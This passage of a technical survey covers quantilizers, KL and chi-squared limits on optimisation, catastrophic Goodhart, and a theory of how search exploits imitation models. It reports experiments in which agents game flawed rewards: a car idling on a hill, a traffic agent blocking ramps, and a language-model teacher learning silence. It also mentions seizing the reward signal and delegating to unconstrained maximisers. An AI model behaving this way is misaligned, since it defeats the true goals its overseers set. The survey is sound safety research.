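This agent's base distribution is uniform over states and involves no human data. Everitt and colleagues show that a uniform distribution over actions could be much worse. In their example, one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. An agent that adds randomness to its choice of action nearly always reaches the corrupt state, while one that picks randomly between the two states reaches it half the time.

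Gillen later worked with a team on whether a system should quantilize at all when its evaluator is known to be unreliable. The *AISC team report* (2023) concludes that if the system's probability estimates for the true value are well calibrated, it should maximise the expected true value. Those estimates already account for very high scores often being errors. The case for a quantilizer is that designers rarely know how the largest errors are distributed, and the best action can depend heavily on that distribution.

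### Repeated decisions

As in best-of-n sampling, the factors of 1/q multiply over a series of choices. A system that makes 100 decisions at q = 0.01 can make a particular sequence 100^100 = 10^200 times as probable as under the base policy. A language model that quantilized each token at q = 0.5 could make a particular 500-token answer about 10^150 times as probable. If it quantilized whole answers at q = 0.01 instead, no answer could become more than 100 times as probable.

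The multiplication does no harm if the decisions are independent and the total cost is the sum of a separate cost for each. Each part is then at most 1/q times its value under the base policy, and so is the total. Taylor gave an example in which the costs do not add up this way. A trading program buys or sells one share each minute, and another computer records the choices as ones and zeros. After a million minutes, that computer runs the record as a program. Each trade is harmless and has a probability of one half under the base policy, but one sequence of trades would encode a dangerous AI system.

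The general remedy is to quantilize whole plans. Suppose a system plays two games. In each, it picks a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, and the base policy picks uniformly. Quantilizing each game at q = 1/8 restricts both numbers to between 0.875 and 1. The average total is 1.875, but the expected cost could be up to 64 times the base policy's. Quantilizing the pair at q = 1/8 instead keeps every pair that adds up to at least 1.5. The average total falls to 1.67, and the expected cost is at most 8 times the base policy's. Gillen notes that a planner can still choose its actions one at a time if it samples each from the right distribution given the earlier ones.

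The same problem arises when many copies of a system are running. Suppose a market crashes only if ten large funds all sell in the same minute, and human traders at each fund would independently sell in 5% of minutes. The chance of a crash in any minute is then about one in ten trillion. If each fund instead uses a 0.1-quantilizer whose evaluator scores selling highest, each sells half the time, and the chance is about one in a thousand. Each quantilizer stays within its limit of making any action at most 10 times as likely, but together they make the crash about ten billion times as likely.

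Actions that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. Suppose doctors give a powerful antibiotic to 5% of patients, and resistant bacteria spread if the share exceeds 30%. A 0.1-quantilizer that overrates the drug could prescribe it to half of all patients. No single prescription causes the harm, so a cost measured separately for each prescription would miss it. The theorem covers this case if the developer treats all the prescriptions as one action, but then a single factor of 1/q applies to the whole series instead of to each prescription.

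Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilizers in 2018 to Markov decision processes, the standard model of a system that acts repeatedly and whose next state depends on its current state and action. In Kosoy's version, each state carries an unknown penalty. The system looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − η·maxₛ [Z(s)/Z₀(s)]

where Z(s) is the share of time the policy spends in state s, Z₀(s) is the share under the base policy, and η is the base policy's average penalty. Steps nearer the present may count for more in these shares.

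Suppose the base policy spends 1% of its time in a state with a reward of 1 and the rest in a state with a reward of 0. For a policy that always stays in the first state, the ratio is 100. If η is 0.005, that policy guarantees 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and is the best choice. If η is 0.02, it guarantees only 1 − 2 = −1, and the best choice is to spend the same share of time in each state as the base policy does.

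This approach limits how often the system visits each state, so the factors don't multiply over time. Kosoy also proved that an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time. The method assumes that penalties are assigned to states. In Taylor's trading example, it would protect against the dangerous program only if the state description included the other computer's record.

### The limited-output objection

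The LessWrong user itaibn0 argued in 2021 that a quantilizer is equivalent to an optimiser with a limited amount of output. Suppose the base policy picks strategies by choosing random bits. A strategy that takes n bits to write down then has a probability of about 2^−n, so a quantilizer with a q slightly below 2^−n does at least as well as the best n-bit strategy. Conversely, an optimiser could refer to a fixed list of randomly generated strategies. One of the first 2^n or so would probably be in the top 2^−n of all strategies, and the optimiser could specify its position in about n bits. MIRI researchers had already considered limiting an AI system's output and found it unsatisfactory, so itaibn0 regarded quantilizers as a failure too.

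The equivalence is roughly right, but it doesn't show that quantilizers are unsafe. If the listed strategies are samples from the base policy, an optimiser that picks the best of 2^n is doing best-of-N sampling with N = 2^n, and its density ratios have nearly the same limit as the quantilizer's. The safety of either system then depends on what is on the list. Random strategies are mostly useless, so finding a good one requires a tiny q. If the list contains actions that people would take, a q of 0.25 corresponds to two bits of output, enough to choose among four of them.

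Limiting the output's length provides no such protection when the output doesn't refer to a list of samples. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* makes this point about systems that improve their own prompts, where a one-line instruction can change a model's behaviour substantially and a long one may barely affect it.

Limits on capability can also be useful in principle. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that however little information reward functions carry about the true value, at least one of them lets an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities improve on existing performance. But a sufficiently capable agent with a crude reward function causes a catastrophe.

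A quantilizer could also bypass its limit on optimisation by building a system that maximises the score. *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. MIRI replies that if delegating to a maximiser is very unusual under the base policy, a quantilizer will be less likely to do it. The strength of this reply depends on the base policy, since many engineers routinely use optimisation software.

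### Experiments with games and robots

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In Mountain Car, a car had to reach a finish line on a hill, but the score measured only how far right it was. In the second task, a hopping robot had to stay upright and move forward, but the score measured how far it leaned forward. In the third, a pinball game, players can collect many points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, and the true value subtracted a penalty for doing this.

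Carey ranked recordings of people performing each task by the flawed score and trained a network to imitate the top fraction q, with q between 0.01 and 0.5. Reinforcement learning on the flawed score exploited it in all three tasks: the car stayed on the hill without finishing, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning in all three. Imitating all the recordings was a stronger baseline, which the quantilizers clearly beat only on the hopping robot task, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than it on the other two.

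These results don't follow the theory closely. Pinball was the only task in which the hidden part of the true value had an upper limit, so it was the only one for which the theorem gave a useful guarantee. The robot did well because the recordings in which it leaned forward most were also better by the true measure. Small samples may explain some of the weaker results, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is only about four games, compared with 38 for the robot. Also, the bound applies to an exact quantilizer, and a network trained on a few examples may behave differently.

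### Quantilizers and language models

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn considered how to build a quantilizer from a language model. The developer would ask the model how a good person would carry out a task, sample many answers and select from the best. Jermyn doubted that this would help much. Stricter selection makes the answers more capable but less typical of the people the developer trusts. It also takes many samples, about 100 to reach the top 1%, which is only 6.6 bits of selection.

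One commenter replied that a quantilizer is meant to be safer than other optimisers, not safer than the language model itself. The commenter also suggested training a second model on the selected answers, so that the developer does the sampling only once. Carey's networks worked in a similar way.

A prompt can act like a very small q. Carey observed in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) that a model of human text can count as a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a person would write the prompt. If people would write a prompt once in a billion documents, a given answer could be up to a billion times as common in the model's output as in ordinary text. The guarantee relative to ordinary human writing then offers almost no protection, even before any selection by score.

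Very few experiments appear to have tested a quantilizer directly on a language model, even in 2025 and 2026. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the design "more of a theoretical tool" than something practical to build. The closest recent work, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), changes the scores in best-of-n sampling by subtracting a penalty that is larger for answers less typical of the model. This could remove an unusual exploit that a quantilizer would still sometimes select, but only if the penalty correctly identifies the exploit as unusual. A quantilizer's bound holds even for exploits that look ordinary, as long as the base policy rarely produces them.

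## What each kind of limit can guarantee

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on its cap on the density ratio and on a small expected loss under the base policy. Chi-squared and KL limits restrict this ratio less strictly, so their guarantees require stronger assumptions about the evaluator's errors.

### Four limits on one scale

A 0.1-quantilizer multiplies the probability of the top-scoring tenth of options by 10 and drops the rest. Its chi-squared divergence from the base policy is 9, and its KL divergence is ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats. Its total variation distance, the amount of probability moved between options, is 0.9. Each value is the tightest limit on that measure that still permits this quantilizer. The table shows how common a rare exploit could become under each limit.

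| Limit | Exploit starts at 1 in a million | Exploit starts at 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 billion |
| Chi-squared at most 9 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 330,000 |
| KL at most 2.30 nats | 1 in 5 | 1 in 11 |
| Total variation at most 0.9 | 9 in 10 | 9 in 10 |

For a very rare exploit with base probability p, a cap of k on the probability ratio allows a probability of up to k·p, and a chi-squared limit of c allows up to about √(c·p). A KL limit of K nats allows roughly K/ln(1/p), which falls very slowly as p shrinks. A total variation limit allows an increase that doesn't depend on p.

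The expected harm from an exploit is its probability times its size. If rarer exploits are larger, a cap limits the harm only if their size grows no faster than 1/p, where p is the exploit's probability under the prior. A chi-squared limit requires size to grow no faster than about 1/√p, and a KL limit no faster than ln(1/p). These three conditions correspond roughly to errors with a finite average, errors with a finite variance, and errors whose probability falls at least exponentially with their size. A total variation limit works only if no error can exceed some fixed size.

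*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that when a search maximises the score under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more probable are those the evaluator ranks highest. If any other action had gained probability, moving a little of that gain to a top-ranked action would raise the average score without increasing the distance from the base policy, so the search would not have found the best policy allowed. The result holds even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. In the case with one exploit in ten thousand, a limit of 0.1 would let the search take the exploit 10% of the time.

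### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL limit cannot bound a policy's average score if the score has a heavy tail and a finite average under the base policy. For any M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average score above M and a KL divergence from the base policy below ε.

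Suppose the evaluator's error under the base policy exceeds t with probability 1/t², for t of 1 or more. The error then averages 2 and exceeds 10,000 once in 100 million draws. A search that raises the chance of exceeding 10,000 to 0.001 adds about 20 to the average score, because errors above 10,000 average 20,000. The KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.01 nats. The table shows the same gain at three thresholds.

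| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it, before | After | Added score | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 20 | 0.60 nats | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 0.01 nats | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.00015 nats | 100 |

The general proof follows the same steps. Let F(t) be the original chance of a score above t. A search raises this chance to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average score when t is large. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·ln(1/F(t)). With a heavy tail, ln(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. Since c can be any number, the added score can be arbitrarily large. Kwa and colleagues extend the proof to language models, where the score depends only on the finished text.

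A small KL divergence still protects the true value if the true value has light tails. If true values are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a policy within K nats of the base policy can change their average by at most √(2K). At 0.01 nats this is about 0.14, while the score has risen by 20. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". The score rises without limit while the true value is no better than the base policy's, though it need not be worse.

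Selecting everything above a high score, as a quantilizer does, has a similar weakness. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are independent of true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, the selected options' average true value falls back to the base policy's as the threshold rises. With the errors above and standard normal true values, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 improves the average true value by about 0.2, and one with q = 0.0001 by 0.02. If the errors were also standard normal, the improvements would be 1.9 and 2.8. The quantilizer's cap still limits harm, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement over the base policy.

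Capping the score removes the heavy tail in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues note that a language model with a limited text length has finitely many possible answers, so its scores have a maximum. A very high maximum helps little in practice. If the errors in the example stop at a million, a KL limit of 2.30 nats still allows an average error of about 95,000, whereas a chi-squared limit of 9 allows at most 17. A low maximum would protect better, and researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip each reward to between −1 and 1. But clipping can make the score wrong. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to take very large gains or losses into account.

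### Light tails and independence

The guarantee is much stronger when errors have light tails and are independent of true values. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in this case, the true value of the best KL-penalised policy grows without limit as the penalty's weight β approaches zero, provided that true values have no maximum. The best policy multiplies each option's probability by e^(score/β). If the score is true value plus error, this factor splits into e^(true value/β) and e^(error/β). Because true value and error are independent, the search reweights true values exactly as it would with a perfect evaluator. For example, if true values start with a standard normal distribution, their average rises to 1/β.

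The theorem is slightly too general as stated, because it needs errors whose tails fall faster than every exponential, as normal tails do. Kwa and colleagues' definition of a light tail also covers an error that exceeds t with probability e^−t. For that error, the average error becomes infinite as β falls to 1, when the average true value in the normal example has reached only 1. For β below 1, the penalised score has no maximum.

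Independence is the more demanding assumption. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which true values are standard normal and errors average zero at every true value. The errors have a standard deviation of 2 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and are zero otherwise. Nearly all very high scores then come from mediocre options with large errors, because a true value of 6 is far rarer than an error of 5. As the score required for selection rises, the average true value of the selected options levels off. Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, though the calculation gives 1.

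They also tested whether the scores of real reward models have heavy tails, using an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. The OpenAssistant model's scores for 30,000 random token strings looked roughly normally distributed. So did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, but its scores for random strings were ambiguous.

Random samples reveal little about the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also ran an algorithm that repeatedly changes tokens to raise Starling's score. The best text it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's own texts. That text was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats, yet its average score would rise by only 0.02. The heavy-tail theorem requires the opposite pattern, but the algorithm explored a tiny part of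 more than 10^2000 possible texts. The tests also measured scores rather than errors, and light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed.

If reward-model errors were light-tailed and independent of true values, over-optimization should not occur, yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed it repeatedly. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true values, since answers with features that a reward model scores too highly may also be worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

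### A bound from the spread of errors

A chi-squared limit gives a guarantee without assuming independence or any particular shape of tail, provided that the errors have a known standard deviation. Bakshi and Bose prove this in a few lines. Let w be an option's density ratio, e the evaluator's error on it, and E₀ an average under the base policy. The error averages E₀[e] before the search and E₀[w·e] afterwards. The apparent gain in score therefore exceeds the true gain by

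E₀[w·e] − E₀[e] = E₀[(w − 1)·(e − ē)]

where ē is the average error under the base policy. Subtracting ē changes nothing because w − 1 averages zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most the standard deviation of w times the standard deviation of e:

|apparent gain − true gain| ≤ σ·√χ²

Here σ is the spread of the errors and χ² is the chi-squared divergence. An error shared by all options does no harm because it does not increase σ. The bound is exact for the worst-case errors, which overrate each option in proportion to w − 1.

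A search can therefore guarantee a true gain of its apparent gain minus σ√χ². The same inequality, applied to the scores, shows that the apparent gain is at most τ√χ², where τ is the spread of the scores under the base policy. If σ is at least as large as τ, the guarantee can never be positive, and the best choice is not to search. If σ is smaller, the best guarantee comes from the density ratio

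w = max(0, (score − c)/λ)

where c makes the probabilities add up to 1 and λ satisfies λ√χ² = σ. Lowering λ strengthens the search. The guarantee rises until λ√χ² has fallen to σ and declines after that, so a planner that knows σ can work out from its own weights when to stop.

The next table compares several searches when scores are normal with τ = 1 and errors have σ = 0.6.

| Search | Apparent gain | √χ² | Guaranteed true gain |
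|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1.75 | 3.00 | −0.05 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 2.67 | 9.95 | −3.3 |
| Best-of-5 | 1.16 | 1.33 | 0.36 |
| Best-of-100 | 2.51 | 7.02 | −1.7 |
| KL penalty, β = 1.2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 2.00 | 7.32 | −2.4 |
| Optimal chi-squared weights | 1.23 | 1.42 | 0.38 |

The optimal weights drop the lowest-scoring 48% of options and weight the rest in proportion to how far their scores exceed the cut-off. Best-of-5 gives nearly the same guarantee, so the strength of a search matters more here than its exact form. The negative entries are for the worst possible errors. If scores and true values were jointly normal with the same spreads, and errors were unrelated to true values, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 would gain 1.7 on average.

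The condition for searching at all is simpler when the developer rescales true values to the evaluator's units with the straight line that best predicts scores from true values. The spread of the errors is then τ√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between scores and true values under the base policy. This is smaller than τ unless ρ is zero, so the developer can certify some gain exactly when ρ is positive. The correlation must hold for the options that the search compares, and high accuracy on other data doesn't establish that.

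No selection method could do much better with the same information. Huang and colleagues proved a limit of about √(C·ε²) for all such methods, which has nearly the same form because C is the better policy's chi-squared divergence plus one.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues apply a chi-squared penalty to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons of answers without a separate reward model. At the KL-penalised optimum, an answer's reward is β ln w plus a constant, so DPO substitutes β ln w for the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the language model to the comparisons. Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) uses β(w + ln w) instead.

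If rewards range from 0 to R, this small change lowers the maximum density ratio at the optimum from about e^(R/β) under the KL penalty to about 1 + R/β under χPO. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these are about 22,000 and 11. The new expression corresponds to a penalty that adds the KL divergence to the chi-squared divergence (defined as half the variance of w). The chi-squared part limits the density ratio, and the KL part keeps every answer's probability above zero. With a chi-squared penalty alone, an answer's probability could fall to zero, and its reward could then no longer be calculated from that probability.

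With n comparisons, χPO falls short of any better policy by an amount at most proportional to √(C/n), where C measures how well the base policy covers that better policy. Methods without this protection need the base policy to cover every policy that training could produce. The guarantee assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the language model can represent the ideal penalised policy. The bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 400 for R = 3. The best β depends on C, which developers don't know.

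Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a choice among four actions. One action is always worth 0.5, and the base policy takes it half the time. Two rare actions each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data. One of them is worth 1 and the other 0. The fourth action is also worth 0. About 13.5% of the time, the data contain neither rare action, so they can't show which one is good, and the evaluator may choose wrongly.

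For n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the KL-penalised optimum then takes the bad rare action 96% of the time and loses 0.48 compared with always taking the safe action. The χPO optimum takes it 0.5% of the time and loses 0.003. At β = 0.145, the KL-penalised optimum loses only 0.03, so this example mainly shows how sensitive the KL penalty is to β. Huang and colleagues give a more complicated example in which no value of β works for DPO.

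They also trained a language model with a billion parameters to summarise online posts, and GPT-4o compared the trained model's summaries with a baseline. The table gives the win rates.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

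The first row is the standard setting for DPO, and the difference there is well within the margin of error. χPO's advantage appears when the penalty is weak or training continues for too long. Part of this advantage comes from stronger restraint, since χPO stayed much closer to the base policy at the same β. The table doesn't show which method would do better if both were equally far from the base policy.

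### Actions taken and states visited

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, apply the chi-squared bound to agents that act over many steps. They assume that the score and the true reward have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere the two can differ by any amount. With both measured in standard deviations under the base policy, the score equals r times the true reward plus a remainder with a spread of √(1 − r²). Applying the same inequality to the remainder gives

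true gain ≥ (1/r)·[score gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

If r is 0.8 and a search gains 0.80 in score at a chi-squared divergence of 1, its true gain is at least 0.25. This divergence compares how much time the two policies spend in each state and on each action. Kosoy's version of the quantilizer makes the same comparison for states. The usual RLHF penalty instead compares the policies' action probabilities in each state.

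These can differ greatly over many steps. Suppose a controller repeatedly chooses between a slightly higher and a slightly lower dose of a drug. The base policy picks each half the time, and a new policy picks the lower dose 55% of the time. The KL divergence is only 0.005 nats per decision. But after 1,000 decisions, the new policy has given on average 100 more low doses than high ones, more than three standard deviations from the base policy's average of zero.

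Laidlaw and colleagues found this kind of drift in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the score overweighted the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy took similar actions, but its patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee a true gain in general. Comparing actions is equivalent to comparing states for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but not when a model holds a long conversation or uses tools.

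Calculating the divergence between the states two policies visit is infeasible to do directly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to tell the policies' states apart and estimated the density ratio from its output. They tested penalties in five environments. In the traffic simulator, the score was average vehicle speed, and an agent trained without a penalty blocked a motorway's entry ramps, which let cars already on the road go faster. The table shows the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), in thousands for traffic and glucose.

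| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| States, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| States, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
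| States and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| States and actions, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

Penalizing states instead of actions made more difference than replacing KL with chi-squared. In the glucose and pandemic simulators, every penalty on states clearly improved on the base policy, while no penalty on actions did. Chi-squared clearly outperformed KL in the gridworld, but a KL penalty on states gave the best result in the pandemic simulator, and the difference between the two with the language model was within the variation between runs. These results use the best penalty weight for each method, judged by the true reward, which a real designer couldn't observe. Laidlaw and colleagues report that chi-squared penalties worked over a wider range of weights, which may matter more in practice.

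Chi-squared weights weren't clearly better in Bakshi and Bose's robot planner either. Under hard search, they raised HalfCheetah's return from 262 to 364 but lowered Hopper's from 356 to 303, and they barely changed the arm's results. At the same KL distance from the planner's proposals, chi-squared and exponential weights gave similar true returns, so chi-squared weights helped mainly by staying closer to the proposals.

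The optimal-search theorem protects against the worst case, and Bakshi and Bose's measurements reflect this. Given the actual spread of the errors, which a deployed robot wouldn't know, the rule did not lose true return at any of 2,042 states. Ordinary hard search gained more on average in ten of thirteen settings, but at its worst state in each setting it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations of true return. A robot that replans at every step has many chances to reach such a state.

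## An imitation is not the person imitated

The guarantees described so far all measure distance from the base policy, but developers usually trust a person, and the base policy is only a model of that person. In a typical case, *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026), the base policy of a KL-penalised planner is fitted to recorded behaviour. However strong the penalty, it can only return the planner to that fitted policy. Cohen and colleagues argue that the gap between the model and the person becomes dangerous when search is strong, because a good imitation has to allow for things the person would never do.

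### Close to the model, far from the person

In their simplest example, a person always calls tails on a coin flip, and a model of the person gives heads a probability of 0.5%. Training an imitator reduces KL(person ‖ model), which here is −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats, so the model is nearly perfect by that measure.

A policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes calls heads and the person never does. The policy's divergence from the person can therefore be unlimited even when the policy's divergence from the model and the person's divergence from the model are both small. A search allowed 1 nat of divergence from the model could raise the probability of heads to about 30%, and one allowed 5.3 nats could call heads every time.

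### Why a good imitator leaves room for exploits

A Bayesian imitator keeps many candidate models of the person, each with a weight. After each action the person takes, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate assigned to that action. Its own prediction, including in new situations, is the weighted average of the candidates' predictions.

Suppose such an imitator has seen a manager answer 1,000 emails. One candidate model always replies. Another replies until the first email in Portuguese arrives, then never replies again. None of the 1,000 emails was in Portuguese, so both candidates predicted every action correctly and their relative weights have not changed. If the second candidate started with a thousandth of the first one's weight, it still has a thousandth. When the first Portuguese email arrives, the imitator assigns a probability of about one in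 a thousand to not replying, even if the manager would never ignore an email. Another million emails in English would not lower this probability.

Search can then amplify the small probability. A policy that ignores the Portuguese email has a divergence of about 6.9 nats from the imitator. Ignoring all later emails adds no further divergence, because the imitator updates on the first silence as evidence about the manager. That silence rules out the candidate that always replies, and the remaining candidate predicts silence from then on.

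Two further premises concern simplicity. First, Cohen and colleagues argue that policies with nearly the highest possible score tend to be simple, meaning that a short program can specify them. "Find the actions with the highest score" is a short instruction even if the resulting actions are complicated. The second premise is that a good predictor gives simple candidates more weight than complicated ones, so it is especially slow to rule out simple behaviour. If both premises hold, search looks for behaviour that the imitator has not ruled out.

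### Little constraint in new situations

Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian predictor whose hypotheses are all possible computer programs. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^−n. No computer can run this predictor exactly.

The theorem applies to any event that has not happened before, such as the first Portuguese email. Once the event happens, some policy scores as close to the maximum as desired while diverging from the imitator by a total of less than Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats. Δ is the length of the instructions needed to recognise the event, compute the score and set the target score, plus a fixed length of code for the search.

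The proof modifies every program in the imitator's collection:

1. The modified program behaves like the original until the event happens, and then switches to the high-scoring policy. It is at most Δ bits longer, so it starts with at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight.
2. The two programs make identical predictions until the event, so no amount of earlier data changes the ratio of their weights.
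3. When the event happens, the modified programs together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, and they all predict that the person will now follow the high-scoring policy.
4. Whatever that policy does, the imitator therefore gives it at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the policy itself does. The density ratio never exceeds 2^Δ, which limits the KL divergence to Δ bits.

If the switch takes 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of code, the limit is 693 nats in total for as long as the system runs afterward. A developer who allowed an average of 10 nats per answer would have allowed more than that after 70 answers. The policy can also copy the imitator until a suitable event happens, which uses none of the allowed nats and leaves them all for later.

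The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. More data helps only because, as simple events occur, the simplest event still to come becomes more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof relies on events such as the arrival of a particular time step, and some of these are irrelevant in practice. Step 10^100, for example, is simple to describe, but no system will run that long. The practical worry is simple new events within a system's lifetime, and Cohen and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving cars still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

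The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy exists within the budget, but not that a search would find it or that it would do harm. To address harm, Cohen and colleagues consider a setting in which only unsafe strategies, such as taking control of the reward signal, can earn nearly the maximum reward permanently.

### A teacher that says nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B, before any fine-tuning. The model continued a conversation between a teacher and a student. Reinforcement learning changed the teacher's words, and the original Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a separate sentiment model gave the teacher a reward between 0 and 1, higher for more positive replies. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

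The original Mixtral was also the base policy. With an ordinary KL penalty, the agent either found a high-reward strategy and ignored the penalty, or never started learning. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a policy network that enforces a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

With a divergence limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student also said nothing. The sentiment model scores an empty reply as neutral (0.5), and many empty replies fit into 256 tokens. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more of them. With a limit of 10 nats, it could not change the spacing or make silence certain, but it used almost all of the allowed divergence to make silence more likely. In both cases, most of the divergence came in the first few replies, and further silence added little.

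GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it preferred the first agent named in each row.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the base policy shows it once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". They infer that the agent was further from the people who wrote the training text than from the model that imitates them.

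That inference is reasonable, but nobody measured the divergence from real conversations, and the 10-nat agent was silent only part of the time. Mixtral may also have learned empty turns from text that isn't conversation, such as blank templates. The base policy would then still be a poor model of a trusted teacher, but not because it was uncertain about a new situation.

The experiment also did not test the premise that high-scoring policies are simple because they score highly. Silence is simple and probably close to optimal for this reward, but a different reward could have favoured something complicated. The experiment does support the rest of the argument, which is that a search can redirect an imitation towards simple behaviour that people rarely show, and incur little penalty for doing so.

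### Total divergence and divergence per token

Developers often report KL divergence as an average per token, which hides a one-off switch. The switch to silence in the email example adds 6.9 nats, which averages 0.069 nats per token over 100 tokens and 0.0007 over 10,000. A limit of 0.01 nats per token would block the switch in the short text, where the total allowed is 1 nat, and easily allow it in the long one, where the total is 100.

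Cohen and colleagues tested this by doubling the length of the conversation to 512 tokens without changing the total budget, which halved the allowed divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, because a longer conversation has more room after the switch. This happened even though the lower divergence per token might be expected to make the agent behave more like the base model.

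A fixed-weight penalty has a related weakness when rewards accumulate. At β = 0.1, switching to silence incurs a single penalty of 0.69 points. If each ignored email raised the evaluator's score by 0.01, the total gain would exceed that penalty after 70 emails.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian average with a more cautious imitator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had designed one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps only the leading candidate models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

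Suppose one leading candidate gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The imitator takes the actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and asks for help the other 20% of the time. When the Portuguese email arrives, one candidate gives silence zero probability and the other gives replying zero probability, so the imitator always asks for help, and the answer eliminates the wrong candidate.

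As long as the true model of the person is among the leading candidates, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a limit on the first also limits the second. If the person would never do something, a policy with a finite divergence from the imitator can't do it either. The theorem's modified programs lose their effect because adding a candidate can only lower the imitator's probabilities.

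The imitator keeps a candidate model if its weight is at least a chosen number α times the combined weight of that candidate and all those ranked above it. If the true model starts with weight w, it stays among the leading candidates forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. Setting α to w/100 makes this bound 99%. But developers don't know w, and the guarantee fails if no candidate matches the person exactly. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that for real people there will always be some mismatch.

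### How often it would have to ask

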